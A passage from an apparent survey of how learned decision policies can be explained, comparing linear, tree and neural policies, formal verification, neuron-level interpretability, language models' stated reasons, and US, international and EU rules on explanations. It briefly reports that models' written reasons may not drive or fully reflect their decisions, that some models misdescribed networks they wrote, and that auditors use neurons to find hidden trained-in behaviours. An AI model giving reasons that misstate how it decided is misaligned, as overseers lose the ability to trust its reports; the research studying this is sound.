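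However, the researchers had used the same weights to design the unusual apartments. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they could see that it would greatly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model. The weights were therefore useful for finding faults in the model, even though they distracted people who were judging a single apartment. A bank might let its validator examine the full policy before use, and warn the staff who handle individual cases when a case is unusual.

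None of these studies gave one group of professional reviewers a readable policy and another group a network with good testing tools, then counted the faults each group found. So far, the claim that reviewers catch more faults in readable policies rests on a few striking examples. Part of the advantage of readable policies also comes from automated checks. A program, rather than a reader, found the 88 faulty paths in the thermostat tree for Tucson.

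### The price of readability

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, contrary to a common belief, readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones when the features are meaningful, and that developers should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models. Some research on learned policies supports this view. In 2018 Mania, Guy and Recht used little more than a random search over weights to find linear policies that could control simulated robots. In 2022 Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Kohler and colleagues cite both results, but object that nobody had checked whether such oblique trees are readable.

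Akrour and colleagues warn that restricting a policy to linear rules can severely limit its quality. If a simple policy can only poorly imitate a network's behavior, it may do better with a simpler behavior, such as crawling instead of running. Their method uses a short list of recorded states, each with its own action, and blends the actions of the states closest to the current one. With only ten recorded states, it learned to make a simulated ant described by 28 features walk, and they report that it matched neural networks on several such tasks.

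Even if a good readable policy exists, training may not find it. *SPOT* (2025) explains that this is a particular problem for trees because the standard method picks one test at a time and can produce an arbitrarily bad tree, and because the choice of tests for a policy must also account for how actions affect later states.

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, makes trees easier to train. Training a neural network normally adjusts each of its numbers slightly in the direction that improves the reward. Moving a tree's threshold slightly usually changes no actions, so there is no such direction to follow. SYMPOL runs the tree with its ordinary yes-or-no tests, but calculates the adjustments as if each test were a smooth curve. This trains the tree directly, so the finished tree isn't a copy of another policy. A separate neural network estimates future reward, but only during training.

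These are the average rewards over 25 test episodes, where higher is better:

| Task | Tree trained by SYMPOL | Distilled tree with up to eight levels | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

The SYMPOL trees had about 50 nodes on average, and the distilled trees had about 290. On the first three tasks, a readable tree loses little or no performance. The tree for the car on the hill follows a simple strategy of accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, by an amount that depends mainly on its position. On LunarLander, only the network lands the craft.

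In one of the grid tasks with lava, SYMPOL's tree earned a reward of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which presents the same method, notes that trees are best suited to tasks with distinct categories. An ordinary tree can split states only at fixed values of single features. The car's linear policy separated pushing left from pushing right with one sloping line, which a tree would have to approximate with a series of such splits. Trees still generally did better than linear policies when Qian and colleagues distilled networks for Atari games and LunarLander.

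A readable tree can solve LunarLander, at least in the version with continuous controls. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 32 end points averaged 206 on that version, above the usual threshold for solving the task. The score of −57 in the table probably reflects the difficulty of training as well as the limits of small trees.

Studies can also disagree because they use different features and standards. Delfosse and colleagues' trees did at least as well as their neural agents on all nine Atari games they tried, and slightly better on Seaquest, where every copy in Kohler and colleagues' benchmark failed. Delfosse and colleagues compared the trees with neural agents they had trained themselves, whereas Kohler and colleagues used a fixed score and also limited the size of their trees. Most importantly, Delfosse and colleagues gave their trees ready-made distances and speeds, removed features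 they considered irrelevant, and in some games added rewards to guide training. Unlike a neural network, an ordinary tree can't work out a distance for itself. When they removed the distances and speeds, the tree agents got worse on six games, but neural agents with the same inputs got noticeably worse on only one.

Much of the extra work a readable policy requires is in preparing its features, and Rudin's argument depends on somebody having done that work. In the Atari experiments, software read the objects' positions from the game's memory. A car would have to get them from cameras, usually through a neural network. If a tree brakes because a pedestrian is 12 metres away, a reviewer can read that reason exactly but can't see how the network calculated the distance.

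The performance loss from using a readable policy instead of a network varies too much between tasks for a general rule, but a developer can measure it for any one task. A reviewer asked to accept a network can reasonably request the best readable policy the developer could train and compare its score with the network's. If the network scores only slightly higher, there is little reason to accept it. If it scores much higher, the reviewer can weigh the performance lost by choosing the readable policy against the value of better reasons for its decisions.

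### The three classes against the five requirements

The comparison below applies the five requirements for a reason to a policy that makes the decisions itself. It assumes that the features are quantities people can recognise and check.

| Requirement | Linear policy | Tree policy | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of the actual computation | Yes, the weighted sum is the computation | Yes, though the path may include tests that made no difference | The full calculation is true but too long to use, and shorter accounts are usually approximations |
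| Reproducible by someone else | Yes, with the weights and a calculator | Yes, by following the path | The action is, if the bank or manufacturer keeps the exact version; an attribution also requires the method's settings and reference set |
| Consistent across like cases | The same weights apply to every case, but can change sign after retraining if features overlap | Cases on the same path get the same reason, but similar cases can fall on different sides of a threshold | Similar cases can get very different explanations unless someone has proved a limit on how the policy varies |
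| Open to dispute | Anyone can correct an entry and recalculate, and the smallest change is easy to find | Anyone can correct an entry and follow the new path, and the smallest change is easy to find | Someone with access can correct an entry and rerun the policy, but proving that a change is the smallest can be infeasible |
| Intelligible | Yes, with a handful of features | Usually for one action, and for the whole policy only if the tree is small | Only for networks with a few units |

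## Can proofs, analysis of the network or the policy's stated reasons do better?

Someone who has a neural policy's weights can do more than approximate how its outputs depend on its inputs. Software can prove that the policy takes a certain action in every state within some range. An analyst can look for the units that caused an action, then change them to see whether the action changes. If the policy is a language model, it can also write out reasons for its actions, but these are evidence about the policy only if they affected what it did.

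### Proving what a policy does across a range of states

Suppose we want to prove that the two-unit thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is between 10 and 16 °C, it is between −10 and 10 °C outside, and at most four people are present. These ranges contain infinitely many temperatures, so testing can't cover them all.

A verifier calculates limits on each unit instead. Unit a, which is max(0, 21 − T − 0.1·O), is smallest when both temperatures are at their highest, where it equals 4. Unit b, which is max(0, N − 0.5·T + 8), is largest with four people in a room at 10 °C, where it equals 7. The score, 1.5·a − 0.8·b, is therefore at least 0.4. That isn't enough, because the heating needs a score above 0.5. But the calculation was too pessimistic, since it used a room at 16 °C for one unit and a room at 10 °C for the other. Splitting the range in two fixes this:

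| Room temperature | Smallest a | Largest b | Score is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16 °C | 4 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 10 to 13 °C | 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 13 to 16 °C | 4 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Both halves are above 0.5, which completes the proof. In this technique, called branch and bound, the software keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a state that breaks the property. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that the leading verifiers can also split on whether a particular unit is active, and that they process many pieces in parallel.

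The result can serve as a reason for a single action. If a tenant asks why the heating came on at 15 °C, the answer is that it comes on in every state in this range. This is true, another verifier can reproduce it, and it applies equally to every other tenant in the range. Correcting a sensor reading would not change the action if the corrected state is still in the range. However, the policy may also act the same way outside the range. Under the same conditions, the heating would also come on at 17 °C, so "because the room was below 16 °C" would be misleading.

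A reviewer also has to trust the verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. If a tool reports that a property fails, anyone can check by running the network on the state the tool found. No equally quick check exists for a report that a property holds. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported failure only if the tool that reported it produces a valid counterexample. A validator who receives a proof from the team that built the policy should therefore run a second verifier.

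### Two lines that enclose the policy

Verifiers usually calculate more than a lowest and highest score. The standard technique finds two linear functions of the features, one that the policy's output never falls below within the range and one that it never exceeds. For the thermostat with one person in the room and 10 °C outside, such a pair for room temperatures from 18 to 21 °C is

30 − 1.5·T ≤ score ≤ 21 − T

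At these temperatures b is zero and a is max(0, 20 − T), which bends at 20 °C. The lower line continues the sloping part past the bend, and the upper line joins the two ends of the range. Since the heating needs a score above 0.5, the lower line guarantees that it is on below about 19.66 °C, and the upper line guarantees that it is off from 20.5 °C upwards. Between those temperatures, the lines don't determine whether the heating is on or off.

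LIME would also describe the policy near one state with a linear function, but its line only has to fit on average. The two lines here hold at every temperature in the range, so they give a proven limit on how much the policy can vary, which a gradient does not. Akinwande and colleagues use such lines to prove that systems are safe, not to explain decisions, but a bank could also give them to an applicant to show which changes are certain to lead to approval, which are certain to lead to refusal, and which remain unclear.

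The lines are always valid, but they may be far apart, and the gap grows as the range widens and more units bend inside it. For a large network, the range in which they guarantee anything useful may be too narrow to include any change the applicant could make.

### Proving what happens over time

Proving that the heating comes on below 16 °C doesn't prove that the room gets warm, because the heater might be too weak. For that, the verifier needs equations for the room as well as the network. Akinwande and colleagues write the next state as

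next state = state + (natural change + effect of the action + disturbance) × length of the step

Here, a system is safe if every starting state leads to the goal within a set number of steps without entering a forbidden state. Reachability analysis proves this by calculating, for each step, a region that contains every state the system could be in.

Each region has to be slightly too large to ensure that it contains every state the system could reach, and the excess compounds. Suppose the calculation overstates the region's width by 5% at every step. After one day of thermostat decisions, or 96 steps, the region would be about 108 times too wide and would probably include forbidden states that the system can never reach.

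More precise methods avoid much of this excess but can't handle large networks. Akinwande and colleagues try to get both precision and scale by treating all the steps as one long calculation, so that the software tracks how a state depends on earlier ones. They report significant improvements over existing tools, but they describe scale as the central obstacle and say that the best existing tools can't yet handle the networks and physical equations found in autonomous systems. Kaulen and colleagues also call neural network verification an open problem.

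Industry therefore often relies on running many sampled cases. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that this works at scale but provides no guarantees. As a compromise for larger networks, one tool in the 2025 contest offers a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability. That might satisfy a certifier who already accepts small failure rates in mechanical parts.

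### A taxi policy written by a language model

If a system has a limited number of states, software can examine every state a policy can reach. Gross (2026) did this in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* for networks made by weight-space programming, in which a language model writes every weight as a number in its output and no training takes place. The language models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

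This is possible because a few units can represent a rule exactly. If a taxi's fuel is a whole number, then

max(0, fuel − 3) − max(0, fuel − 4)

equals 1 when there are at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. With 6 units it is 3 − 2, and with 3 units it is 0 − 0. A unit in the next layer can combine several such tests, so a language model can settle on a rule in words and translate it into weights.

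In Gross's main task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up passengers and drops them off. Its tank holds 10 units, and two jobs require at least two refuelling stops. Starting from the first state, the software looks up the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the taxi finishes both jobs. Unlike a simulation, this calculation covers every possible course of events, with only a small numerical error.

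Gross ran each language model three times on each of three tasks. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success before the language models had received a list of best actions or a result from the model checker. The software had, however, sent back any answer whose weights had the wrong layout or whose network did not act as the language model had specified. In the task of crossing slippery ice, that maximum is 82.2%, so even a policy that a model checker has proved optimal fails about 18% of the time.

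The taxi networks also show how much a proof can leave out. Gross checked the six networks written for two jobs against two further requirements:

| Requirement | Networks that meet it with certainty |
|---|---|
| Finish two jobs | 6 of 6 |
| Finish three jobs | 4 of 6 |
| Finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel | 4 of 6 |

The networks that failed a further requirement could not have met it. The original proofs were still correct, but they did not cover fuel reserves or what the taxi does after its second job. A reviewer therefore has to ask which properties the developer chose to prove and which obvious ones are missing.

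The share of correct actions would have been a poor substitute for a proof. In one run aimed at the fuel requirement, a language model edited its network using a list of the best action in each state. The network then chose a best action in 98.4% of states, up from 37.9%, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. The language model repaired the network after one round of feedback from the model checker.

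These systems are small, the largest having 16,496 states and a network with two layers of 32 units. The proofs also need an exact model of the environment, which a hospital lacks. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied the same kind of model checking to a treatment policy, using a model of patients derived from about 17,000 records. A proof based on that model applies to a new patient only to the extent that the model matches that patient. Gross also combined the proofs with feature attributions and found that the policy relied mainly on the doses already given rather than on how the patient's condition was changing. Standard evaluation had not revealed this, and a proof about outcomes alone would not have either.

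A proof of this kind is very useful to a safety certifier because the statement is short and covers every case in the model, and a second reviewer can repeat the calculation. The certifier can dispute the choice of property or the model of the environment. But a proof that 95% of patients survive doesn't explain to a patient why the policy raised the dose last night.

### Finding the unit behind an action

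To answer that kind of question, an analyst can look inside the network for the part of the calculation that caused the action. Suppose five people are in a room at 18 °C, it is 10 °C outside, and the thermostat leaves the heating off. Unit a is 2 and unit b is 4, so the score is 3 − 3.2 = −0.2. At this temperature, b is one less than the number of people, which suggests that the heating is off because the room is crowded.

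The analyst can test this by intervening on the network while it runs. Setting b to zero, the value it would have with one person in the room, raises the score to 3 and turns the heating on. Setting a to zero lowers the score to −3.2 and leaves the heating off. This confirms that b kept the heating off in this state, but not that the label "crowding" is right for every state, because b also depends on the temperature.

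An account like this is a shortened version of the policy's own calculation, so it comes close to a direct explanation. Another analyst with the same weights can repeat the test. In a large network, though, the analyst must choose which of thousands of units to examine, and several may perform the same function. Switching off one may then have little effect, even if together they matter a great deal.

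Changes to the weights can also serve as tests. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes an example from Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who introduced weight-space programming in November 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 171,664 weights of a trained policy that was failing to drive a car in a physics game. In a single reply, the language model repaired the policy by changing 3.5% of the weights. Takehi and colleagues concluded from their experiments that such edits can remove an obstacle that hides an ability, but can't add a missing ability. The repair therefore suggests that the policy had already learned most of what it needed to drive. But because the language model changed about 6,000 weights at once, the repair doesn't show precisely what had been wrong.

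### Diagnosing a tractor's steering

Oksanen's own study follows a diagnosis much more closely. The policy is a network with 253 weights that steers a tractor along a path, issuing a command 20 times a second. Oksanen trained it in simulation for a tractor whose steering responds quickly, then moved it to a simulation of a research tractor at the Technical University of Munich. That tractor's wheels start to respond only after 0.45 seconds and then catch up gradually. In this second simulation, the tractor strayed more than two metres from the path on 352 of 512 test paths.

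Ten separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received the weights and a recording of one drive. All ten concluded that the wheels lag behind the commanded angle, which makes the commands build up and the tractor swing from side to side.

If that is right, the policy needs more damping, which makes swings die out faster. Oksanen calculated the damping from the network's weights and the equations for the tractor, and found that the original network had none. Each of the ten runs had proposed new weights without being able to test them. Proposals with more damping failed on fewer paths, with a rank correlation of −0.98. But only two of the ten proposals removed every failure, so a correct diagnosis did not always lead to a working repair.

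GPT-6 Astra did better with feedback from 25 simulated tests. It weakened the policy's response to the tractor's distance from the path and strengthened its response to the commanded angle. The repaired network failed on none of the 512 paths. Scaling the network's output up or down had left at least 170 failures, so the fault was in the balance between the two responses rather than their overall strength. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, although Astra changed more than half of the weights and the test is less precise than switching off a single unit.

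Fable's repair, which also used simulated tests, failed on only one path but reveals much less about the original network. Fable set 227 of the trained weights to zero and wrote a new controller with 25 non-zero weights. A reviewer could learn how this controller works but could not use it to explain what the original network did.

### How accurately can a language model read weights?

Oksanen also tested how well language models could read a similar steering network without running any code. The task was to work out the sign of each input's effect on each hidden unit, meaning whether raising the input would raise or lower the unit's output. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 89 of 96 signs right. That is impressive, but a reviewer need not accept seven errors, since software can calculate the signs exactly.

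The harder question was what each weight does to the tractor's driving. Astra declined to answer for 252 of the 253 weights, on the grounds that nobody can judge the effect of one weight in isolation. In a separate test about the stability of the whole system, it gave the direction of the effect for 248 weights and was right every time, while Fable was right for 227. These results are compatible because a weight's effect on driving depends on the other weights and on how the tractor responds. A reviewer who has only the weights should therefore be as reluctant as Astra was to judge what each one does to the driving.

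Networks were much easier to read when a language model had written them. Astra and Fable each started with every weight at zero and wrote a controller with about 50 non-zero weights. Both used a structure familiar to control engineers, in which one part calculates the desired steering angle from the path ahead and the tractor's current error, and another moves the command towards that angle. The figures Fable gave for its controller's responses were within 3% of what Oksanen measured.

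In simulation, neither network failed on any test path. Astra's had an average error of 4.9 cm and Fable's 7.0 cm, compared with 2.8 cm for the best trained network. On a real field, all the controllers drove without human intervention. Their errors ranged from 12.6 cm for the best trained network to 27.8 cm for the one Fable wrote from zero, with 18.5 cm for a standard hand-designed controller. Oksanen attributes most of the error to the sloping ground, which none of the controllers could correct for.

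A manufacturer might accept a few centimetres of extra error for a controller that an engineer can check line by line. But the evidence comes from one tractor, with one session per language model and starting point. Oksanen also cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but was less accurate on networks of 3,457. Even Astra's readable controller contains two identical units that share one job, so an analyst who switched off only one of them would underestimate its importance.

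### Are the neurons of large models readable?

Language models have billions of weights, and researchers have long thought their individual units, or neurons, too hard to interpret because a single neuron might respond to several unrelated things. Analysts therefore often train a second network to separate a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. They are then studying an approximation of that activity, much as they study an approximation of the model when they use a surrogate.

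*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, disputes this view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90% of them have one main job in the open language model Qwen3-32B. The figure depends on how strong an output has to be to count and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

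In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their outputs with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests whether the description captures what the neuron contributes.

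In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

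Readable neurons don't guarantee a readable reason for an action, because each action may involve a great many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that a model lost little accuracy when they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token (the short piece of text a model processes at one step), but that still leaves 320 neurons in every layer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An accurate list of thousands of clearly labeled neurons would still fail the requirement that a reviewer can finish the work in the time available.

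Analysts can try to shorten the list by using feature attributions to pick out the most important parts, but this brings back the problem that attributions may not reflect what drives the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and similar methods to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model. They then changed the features directly and measured how this affected the model's preference between a positive and a negative word. The methods agreed moderately to strongly with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the features' measured importance were no higher than 0.28. SHAP also did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. Agreement among attribution methods therefore cannot replace changing the features and measuring what happens.

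Partial readings may be enough to find a particular fault. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that reading single neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks completely, now gives more priority to practical work such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A bank's validator similarly needs to find the internal cause of one suspicious refusal, which is a much smaller job than explaining the entire network.

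### Do stated reasons drive the action?

A language model that acts as a policy can state its reasons before it acts, in ordinary language that a reviewer can read. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested whether such reasons influence the action. Their policy follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model that can either reason in writing before answering or answer directly, and scored it from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to speaking and staying silent.

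| Policy | Score | Speaks when it should stay silent | Stays silent when it should speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answers directly | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model, reasons first | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Model trained to answer directly | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| The same trained model, reasons first | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

The best-performing policy gives no reasons. Asking it to give reasons changes its behaviour so much that its score drops to 0.367, which effectively makes it a different policy. A reviewer therefore can't obtain reasons for past decisions by switching the reasoning on afterwards. The developer has to choose at the start between a policy that gives reasons and one that performs better.

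Mendi and Bent tested whether the content of the reasoning matters for the policy that does reason first. A common test is to cut the reasoning short and treat a changed decision as evidence that the policy depends on its reasons. Decisions often changed, but even more changed when the researchers replaced the missing text with neutral filler of the same length. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time. After they allowed for this, keeping the first half of the real reasoning still had a modest but statistically reliable effect, moving decisions towards those the policy made with its full reasoning.

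They also examined the model's internal activity. Before the reasoning began, this activity predicted the decision hardly better than the conversation text did, but after the reasoning it predicted the decision almost perfectly. In the model trained to answer directly, the activity predicted the decision from the start. This fits the view that the reasoning policy reaches its decision while it writes, although predicting a decision from internal activity doesn't prove what caused it.

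Mendi and Bent tried to train the policy to depend more on its reasons by giving it a bonus when cutting its reasoning short changed a correct decision. A policy can earn this bonus by depending on whether there is any reasoning, whatever its content, and the measured dependence on content did not increase. After training, the stated reasons matched the correct type of reason 47% of the time, up from 38%, so they described the conversation better, but not necessarily the decision.

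These experiments used synthetic conversations, and the detailed tests covered only one small model. Larger models may depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its stated reasons could omit more of how it reached an answer.

Reasons written after a decision can still identify what mattered to it. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, used GPT-4o to label messages between pieces of power-grid equipment as normal or critical. In a second request, they gave the model the message and its label and asked it to copy out the parts that supported the label. The copied parts are a post-hoc explanation by the definition used here. They tested these explanations by rerunning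 the classifier on only the cited parts, and then on everything else. The results suggest that the cited parts often did matter to the decision. However, one of the tests was lenient, because an explanation could pass if removing the cited parts merely lowered the model's stated confidence.

Language models can also misdescribe what they have just made. In Gross's experiments, they listed the actions their new networks were supposed to take in a few sample states. In 14 of 67 answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's networks did not match the listed actions. The software caught these mismatches by running the networks, which was possible only because the language model's claims were specific enough to check.

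A bank could require the same of a language model that decides on loans. If the model writes "repayments take up 45% of your income, and I would approve you at 35%", a reviewer can change the figure to 35% and rerun the model to see whether it approves the loan, repeating the test several times if the output varies from run to run.

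## What do regulators and courts accept as an explanation today?

When a US bank uses a neural policy to decide on loans, bank supervisors want the bank's own experts to establish whether the model is sound, while consumer law entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Evidence that satisfies the supervisors may be useless to the applicant.

### Model validation at US banks

For 15 years, US banks checked their models against guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

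SR 26-2 keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which experts critically analyse a model and get the bank to make any changes the model needs. These experts must know the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have influence in the bank. A validator who sees only the charts that the developers chose may have little basis for objecting, even with the influence to do so.

Part of a validator's job is to assess conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. The agencies write that evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They don't define an interpretability measure. A SHAP chart, a surrogate's fidelity score and the number of nodes in a tree could all count as one, although they measure different things.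 A bank could also choose benchmarking, which compares the network's outputs with another model's but doesn't explain them.

The agencies' definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It probably excludes a 40% limit on repayments that a manager wrote down, but includes a decision tree that an algorithm fitted to loan records, because statistics determined the tree's thresholds. So a bank can't avoid validation by turning its network into if-then rules.

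SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, warns banks not to relax. It notes that the Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be a rule under one federal statute, although the agencies had called it guidance, and it predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks challenge their models. Examiners may well do so, but nothing in SR 26-2 requires banks to give them better explanations.

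US guidance on explainability has also become less specific. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In that handbook, the OCC had asked banks to decide whether a model that was hard to evaluate was explainable enough for its intended use. The agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, which may lead to new guidance.

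SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans has to rely on its own governance. The exclusion doesn't define "agentic", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers policies trained by reinforcement learning. A trading policy that places orders without human approval could arguably count as agentic, but it is also a quantitative model of the kind SR 26-2 covers, so a cautious bank would validate it as an ordinary model.

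Little of SR 26-2 concerns the applicant. It defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly problems for the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised the OCC's AI guidance for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

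### Could better performance excuse a weaker explanation?

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises financial supervisors around the world. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the institute, reviews guidelines on model risk from five countries. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but many imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic or ensure that senior managers understand it. Banks would struggle to meet such requirements with deep networks if supervisors interpreted them strictly. More complex models also receive higher risk ratings, so the guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

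The guidelines differ on models that banks buy from vendors. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand such a model must treat it as unfit for use. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. A neural policy with secret weights could therefore be acceptable in Japan but unusable in the United Arab Emirates.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations may misrepresent the model's decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or fail to hold for a wider population. Misleading explanations can look plausible, and there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

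They still see a place for these methods. For critical activities, they suggest that supervisors could require either inherently explainable models or sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes, probably from several methods. Several methods would give a validator more to examine, but they would also give the bank more explanations to choose from, unless it decides beforehand how to handle conflicts between them.

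Their boldest proposal is a waiver for complex models that do not fully meet the standard for explainability. The supervisor would first ask the bank to justify choosing the complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios. The supervisor could grant the waiver if the complex model was unambiguously and significantly better and its shortfall in explainability was limited, taking into account how risky the use was. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, human oversight, and a mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions.

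These safeguards serve different purposes from an explanation. A network without random steps always gives the same output for the same input, so it will pass a repeatability test even if it is wrong. A stop mechanism limits the damage once somebody has noticed a problem or the output has crossed a preset limit. Neither would detect that the policy had relied on an out-of-date debt in one applicant's file.

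The safeguard that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for capital requirements is stronger because it works even if no one understands the model. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some may calculate the amount with their own models. Suppose a standard formula requires €100 million for a group of loans and the bank's network calculates €60 million. If the floor is 80% of the standard amount, the bank must hold at least €80 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter floor for complex AI models than for traditional ones, or allowing complex models only for certain kinds of loan. The floor limits how much the bank can gain from an error in its favour, but there is no obvious equivalent for a person wrongly refused a loan.

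### The insurance supervisors' options

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise a 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets out options for supervisors and insurers. Insurers should be able to explain their AI systems' results meaningfully, especially those that affect customers or the insurer's solvency. They could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones. They could also use a complex model with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the association suggests considering a simpler model. For very complex systems that nobody can explain well enough, it suggests relying on guardrails and human oversight.

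This order of preference is more cautious than the waiver, because doubts about the explanation lead first to a simpler model. But the association's example shows how easily an explanation can seem better than it is. The association suggests that SHAP could help an insurer tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

The customer can't tell from these percentages whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium. They also depend on a reference set that the example doesn't mention. To dispute the premium, she would need to know what the insurer recorded about her driving and what the premium would be if one of those entries were different.

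### "Actually applied": the EU's highest court

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The firm told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that contradicted the poor rating by indicating that her credit standing was very good.

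A court in Vienna had to determine what more the firm had to disclose to her. The court's expert listed four items: the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

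In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

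This rules out some direct explanations as well as some post-hoc ones. The outcomes below are my reading of how the Court's test would apply to a bank's refusal.

| Explanation | Describes what the policy did? | Short enough to follow? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,193 numbers in the network | Yes | No | Fails |
| A 40% limit from a surrogate that the network doesn't follow | No | Yes | Fails |
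| The path through the tree that made the decision | Yes | Usually | Probably passes |
| A counterfactual that the bank has checked on the network | Yes, for one changed input | Yes | Probably passes |
| A SHAP chart that doesn't name its reference set | Only in part | Yes | Unclear |

The surrogate fails because it describes a procedure that the bank didn't apply, however closely it matches the network in other cases. The counterfactual is also post-hoc, but it is a true statement about the network's own behaviour. Under the judgment, an explanation's adequacy depends on whether it is faithful and understandable, and a bank can meet that standard with a neural policy if it tests the explanations it gives people.

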